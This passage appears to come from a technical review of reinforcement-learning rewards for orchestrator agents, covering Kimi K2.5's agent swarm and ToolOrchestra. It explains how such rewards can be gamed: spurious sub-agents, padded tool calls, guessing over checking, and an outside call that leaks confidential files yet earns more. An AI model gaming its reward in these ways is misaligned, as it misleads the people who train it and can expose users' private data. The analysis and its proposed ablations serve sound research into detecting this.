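If three sub-agents share 60 steps of work equally, a stage takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, compared with 51 if they split the work 50, 5 and 5. The limit therefore favours an even division of real work. It hardly penalises padding, because adding ten trivial sub-agents that each run for one step alongside the three real ones leaves the total at 21. The extra sub-agents still use compute, which critical steps don't measure.

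Moonshot's researchers also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. They did not tell the model to work in parallel. The Kimi announcement describes the step measure as a bottleneck that makes working sequentially impractical. The tasks and the limits therefore encourage delegation even after the bonuses end.

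The report's main text doesn't show how often spurious parallelism occurred, or compare training with and without either bonus. It plots training accuracy and average parallelism, which rise together. This is consistent with useful delegation, but idle sub-agents would also raise the parallelism curve.

The evaluation compares the finished swarm with a single K2.5 agent. The swarm scored 78.4% against 60.6% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and 79.0% against 72.7% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts. It also reached target scores on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The swarm could also take many more steps in total, since each sub-agent had a limit of 100 steps. These results support using sub-agents, but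 they can't show how much the orchestrator's training added, because the evaluation doesn't include an untrained orchestrator directing the same sub-agents.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no industrial system other than K2.5 whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It also concluded that Moonshot hasn't published enough for outsiders to reproduce K2.5's optimiser, data and ablations in full.

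### ToolOrchestra and rewards for cost and preference

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to direct search engines, a code interpreter and other language models, some of them much larger than itself. Training did not change any of these tools. The table provides the comparison that K2.5 lacks. It shows Qwen3-8B before and after training, and GPT-5 in the same role, all with the same tools.

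| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5, untrained for this role | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |

The benchmarks cover expert-level questions, factual questions that draw on several documents, and customer-service tasks. With the same tools, training the high-level policy improved every score by 6 to 8 points and cut the average cost on the first two benchmarks by two-thirds. In a pilot test, the untrained Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its problems to GPT-5, despite an instruction to keep costs low.

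The orchestrator learns about each language model from a description. Another model writes it based on the language model's attempts at ten sample tasks and whether they succeeded, so the description reflects how the language model currently performs. The available tools and their prices also varied during training. When Su and colleagues replaced the models with ones the orchestrator had never used, it still outperformed six other orchestrators on all three benchmarks, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0.

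For each of eight attempts at a task, the training system records the number of calls to each tool, whether the attempt succeeded, its cost and its duration. It rescales each quantity to run from 0 for the worst of the eight to 1 for the best, with lower cost and shorter duration counting as better and more calls to a tool counting as more. The reward is

R = Σ pᵢmᵢ if the attempt solved the task, and 0 otherwise.

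Here mᵢ is a rescaled quantity, and pᵢ is a weight from 0 to 1 that reflects how much the user cares about it. A language model writes both the users' preferences and the weights. A failed attempt earns no reward, so the orchestrator can't gain from a cheap but wrong answer, or from calling a favourite tool and then giving up.

A successful attempt can still earn more for unnecessary calls. In the paper's own example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and two models that the employee can run locally, and 0 for everything else, including accuracy, cost and time. Suppose two attempts both solve the task:

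- One searches the local files twice, calls a local model once and uses no outside service.
- The other searches eight times, calls the local model three times and also sends a question to an outside model.

If these are the lowest and highest counts among the eight attempts, the private attempt earns 0, the same as a failure, and the one that sent data outside earns 2. No weight can be negative, so the reward can't penalise an outside call, the one thing the employee wanted to avoid.

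A weight on cost would make padding less attractive, but it can also reward guessing over checking. Suppose accuracy and cost both have a weight of 1. A quick guess that is the cheapest attempt and is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. A checked answer that is the most expensive attempt and is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The guess earns more whether checking costs an extra cent or an extra ten dollars, because the rescaling discards the size of the difference.

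The published figures only partly rule out such behaviour. On the ordinary benchmarks, the trained orchestrator made about 8 calls per task, down from about 12 before training, so it was not padding its work in general. On the tests with stated preferences, it scored higher than all six other orchestrators. But that score also rises with the number of calls to preferred tools, so a high score could reflect repeated calls rather than respect for a preference. The paper doesn't test the effect of removing any reward term.

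### Rewarding only the outcome

An outcome-only reward would remove all these loopholes, leaving only errors in how the outcome is judged. But it gives the orchestrator little to learn from on hard tasks. If an untrained orchestrator succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time. In the other groups every attempt earns 0, so GRPO assigns them all an advantage of zero.

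ToolOrchestra's extra terms don't help when a task fails, because they add reward only for solved tasks. K2.5's bonuses also reward failed attempts, so they help in this case but can reward useless delegations.

Success also doesn't show which delegations helped. Suppose the orchestrator makes ten delegations, nine useful and one pointless, and the final answer is right. Standard GRPO gives the whole attempt one score, so it reinforces the pointless delegation as much as the others. The useful ones should stand out over many attempts, but slowly. If one delegation raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the difference in success rate is twice its standard error only after about 800 attempts with that delegation and 800 without.

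Freezing the sub-agents means that training no longer has to divide credit between them and the orchestrator, but it still has to divide credit among the orchestrator's own decisions. A value function could help by estimating the chance of success before and after each delegation, just as the Bellman equation over skills assigns a value to each choice. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all current methods for language models instead rely on the full return of each attempt.

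In their main experiments, none of the three papers compares its chosen reward with an outcome-only reward while keeping everything else the same, so it remains unclear whether the extra terms were worth their risks. Frozen sub-agents would make this test fairly simple, because a researcher could train two orchestrators over the same sub-agents, one with the extra terms and one without. The researcher could then delete one delegation at a time from each orchestrator's finished jobs and rerun the rest to count the delegations that had made no difference to the answer.
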